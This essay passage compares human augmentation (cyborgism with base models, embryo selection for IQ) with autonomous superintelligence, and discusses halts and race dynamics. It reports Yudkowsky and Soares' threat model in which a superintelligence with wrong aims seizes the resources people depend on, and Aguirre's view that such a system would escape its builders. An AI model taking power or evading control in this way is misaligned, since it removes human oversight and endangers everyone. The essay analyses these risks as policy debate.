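Aguirre uses an analogy to criticize companies that plan to have each AI system align the next. A fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who writes some for the next, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Aguirre asks whether the company will now do what the fern wants. Co-improvement is better because people would check every step instead of only the first. But if they understand less of each new system than of the last, their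 position becomes more and more like the fern's.

Weston and Foerster's position paper contains no experiments. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures. OpenAI's AI research intern still often needed human help in 2026, but the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude was growing fast, so the need for human help may not last long.

### Writing with a language model

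*Cyborgism* involves a person more closely than the other proposals do. Kees Dupuis and janus preferred language models that had not yet been trained to be helpful assistants. Such a model just continues whatever text it receives, and its continuations vary a great deal. In a program called Loom, a researcher can generate several continuations of a paragraph, follow the most promising, edit it, and branch again, so the purpose and judgement come from the researcher.

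In Ashby's terms, this is selection. Suppose a researcher chooses one of eight continuations at 20 points in a text of 1,000 words. Each choice supplies 3 bits, for a total of 60. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, the whole text contains about 5,000 bits, so the model determined nearly all the wording. The researcher's choices may still have determined what the text was about and whether it was any good. But if all the continuations share a mistaken assumption, choosing among them won't remove it.

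People have used Loom and similar programs, but the essay relies on first-hand experience with them rather than a measured comparison with researchers who worked without them. Kees Dupuis and janus hoped the method would speed up AI safety research, but worried that it could also speed up the development of more capable AI.

### Enhancing people instead

All these proposals need an intelligent machine and some way to keep it under human control. Biological enhancement needs neither. It would raise people's own ability, so nobody could take the gain away by switching off a machine.

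Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give augmentation a role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers cannot choose exactly what the AI systems they train will pursue, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would have both reason and ability to take the resources people live on. In their view, engineers can test their methods only on machines too weak to take over, so the first real test would be on a machine powerful enough to do so, and nobody would be left to try again if the methods failed.

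Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without monitoring, whereas Aguirre would require reports starting at roughly 1,000 comparable chips. Yudkowsky and Soares compare present knowledge of how to give AI the right aims to alchemy, and they hope that people much more intelligent than today's researchers could turn it into a science.

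A proposal to halt AI development needs to explain how the halt might end, and human enhancement is one possible answer. But greater intelligence alone probably would not be enough. The people who built the first powerful AI systems were very intelligent, and many of them went ahead despite believing the risk was serious. Enhanced researchers would also need better judgement about when to stop, and nobody knows how to select for that.

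### What embryo selection could add

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing among embryos. During in vitro fertilization, doctors often create several embryos and transfer one. A laboratory could read each embryo's DNA, add up the effects of many genetic variants, and identify the one with the highest predicted IQ.

The expected gain depends on how much the predictions vary between embryos of the same parents. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points. One way to arrive at that number is to suppose that the predictor accounts for half of all variation in IQ, whose standard deviation is 15, and that half of this genetic variation occurs between siblings. More generally, if the predictor accounts for a share *R*² of the variation, the gain is

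*E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2),

where *E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For the best of ten it is 1.54. The last column below applies the same formula to a much weaker predictor.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate (*R*² = 50%) | With *R*² = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
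| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

An average gain of 11.5 points would multiply the number of people with exceptionally high scores. If every couple in a population used the stronger predictor to choose the best of ten embryos, about 0.7% of the children would score above 145, compared with 0.13% now. This roughly fivefold increase takes into account that selection makes the children slightly more alike.

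Current predictors are much closer to the last column. James Lee and colleagues (2018) used the DNA of 1.1 million people to build a score that accounted for 7 to 10% of the differences in cognitive performance. Such scores are worse at predicting differences between siblings, because part of their accuracy in the wider population comes from differences in the homes that parents provide. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that choosing an embryo with the predictors of the time would gain about 2.5 points on average, with a wide range. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect Genomics was advertising a gain of more than six points. With a 5% predictor, a gain that large would take about 100 embryos, far more than most couples can produce.

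Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection in the laboratory. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and select again, without anyone being born in between. They put the gain at no more than 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing the best of ten, and 130 after ten rounds. Those figures assume that the effects of genes keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, and that safe eggs and sperm can be grown from human stem cells. Researchers have so far done this much more convincingly with mouse cells.

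Any version of embryo selection is slow, because a child conceived in 2027 could hardly lead a research project before about 2050. Even if the technique worked perfectly, it could take the place of autonomous superintelligence only if governments held AI back for a generation. Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait, but it would require safely changing many genes in a living brain, and nobody has shown that this raises intelligence.

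### The objections to choosing children

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life, and that intelligence is useful in almost any life. Michael Sandel replied in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that parents who design their children lose the ability to accept them as they are. Disability-rights critics add that parents who select against a trait imply that people who have it should not have been born.

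Savulescu's argument applies to a parent who wants a happy child. Enhancement as a strategy against AI risk is harder to defend, because it would bring children into the world to solve a problem that adults had created. The children could not consent to this. They could later refuse to become AI researchers, and a programme that depended on them would have no good way to respond if they did.

Selecting strongly for one outcome can also have medical side effects. For example, some genetic variants linked to more education are also linked to a higher risk of conditions such as autism and bipolar disorder. Parents could screen for the conditions they know about, but they couldn't screen for effects that nobody has studied.

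People who want to stop superintelligence disagree about human enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a way to avoid the danger. Aguirre lists human bioengineering and eugenics, along with nuclear and space weapons, among the technologies that humanity has already limited. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) condemns an "influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself". Its signatories take augmentation to mean giving people better tools without changing the people themselves.

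### Who would hold the power?

Vinge's warning about a sinister elite is a fair objection to every kind of augmentation. An amplifier that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner has bad intentions. Bengio told CBS News that even if researchers solved the problem of AI pursuing unwanted aims, people might still use very powerful AI against each other for wealth or out of hatred.

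Supporters of augmentation can reply that people have long experience of restraining ambitious people and very little of restraining machines. A dictator with amplified intelligence would still age and need helpers who might refuse. But the need for helpers is a weaker protection than it was. *Engineering the future*, the last main chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, points out that someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists willing to break the law. A capable and obedient tool would remove that obstacle.

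Giving everyone the same amplifier would prevent an elite from forming but would make this danger worse. Aguirre wants to spread power widely but also to keep the most powerful models from public release, since users can strip the safety measures from any model they can download. He proposes keeping control of the models central while spreading the benefits. Public bodies or nonprofits would develop some of the systems, and everyone would have an assistant with a legal duty to put its user first, as a lawyer has to a client. This could spread access to advice, but it does less about who controls the central systems, which is what worried Vinge's reviewer.

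Embryo selection would distribute its benefits less evenly than software. A company can copy a program almost for free, but each family needs its own medical treatment. *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect's service could cost up to $50,000. A government could pay for it, as some already do for fertility treatment, but that would not help children who had already been born.

### Would it only bring autonomous AI sooner?

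Augmented researchers would work on whatever they liked, and many would build more capable AI. Vinge assumed that progress in amplification would help AI, and vice versa. Co-improvement aims to speed up AI research, and *Cyborgism* acknowledges that its own proposal risks doing the same.

The usual reply is that amplification would also speed up safety research, but if it speeds up all research equally, it won't change which work finishes first. Suppose, for illustration, that at the present pace it would take 10 years to build an autonomous superintelligence and 30 to learn how to make one safe. If amplifiers double the speed of all research, the first takes 5 years and the second takes 15, so the dangerous machine still arrives first. To change the order, amplifiers would have to speed up safety research more than three times as much as everything else.

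One solution is to build amplifiers that help safety research much more than other work, as Scientist AI might if it predicted harm well but was hard to turn into an agent. The other is to hold back autonomous AI by law, so that amplification can only help the slower side. Yudkowsky and Soares would hold it back completely, and Aguirre would do so partly. In this example, augmentation is most valuable to people who have already stopped the competition.

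### Rivals who do not wait

Vinge thought nobody could stop the development of autonomous superintelligence, and many people in the AI industry agree with him. If one country limits itself to tools that augment people, another can build an autonomous system that works faster and needs no human approval.

Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would take power from the country that built it, so a race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". If leaders believed this, each country would have a reason to stop even if the other continued. He notes that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. This restraint is encouraging, but it was easy because such soldiers would take almost two decades to grow up and would offer no profit in the meantime. AI systems earn a great deal of money long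 before they become dangerous enough to frighten their owners.

His argument also depends on leaders being confident that the machine would escape control. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of keeping control may still want to build it first. Aguirre admits that large powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted, so he relies on both countries independently deciding not to build superintelligence and then using the chips to check on each other. Vinge wrote before AI depended on such scarce equipment, which is the best reason to think he was too pessimistic about bans.

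Some who call for a slower pace offer augmentation as the alternative. The signatories of the declaration want governments to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In the meantime, they want tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Bengio told CBS News in late 2026 that companies should stop developing more capable systems. He complained that most AI computing power goes into training future machines instead of using the present ones to benefit society.

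AI labs have adopted the language of augmentation more readily than the limits it would place on autonomous AI. OpenAI talks of augmenting people while it automates research, and Anthropic warns about the pace of AI while handing Claude more of the work of building its successors. Both companies can say that people still supervise these systems, but a company that limited itself to augmentation would also have to say which work it will not let AI do alone.
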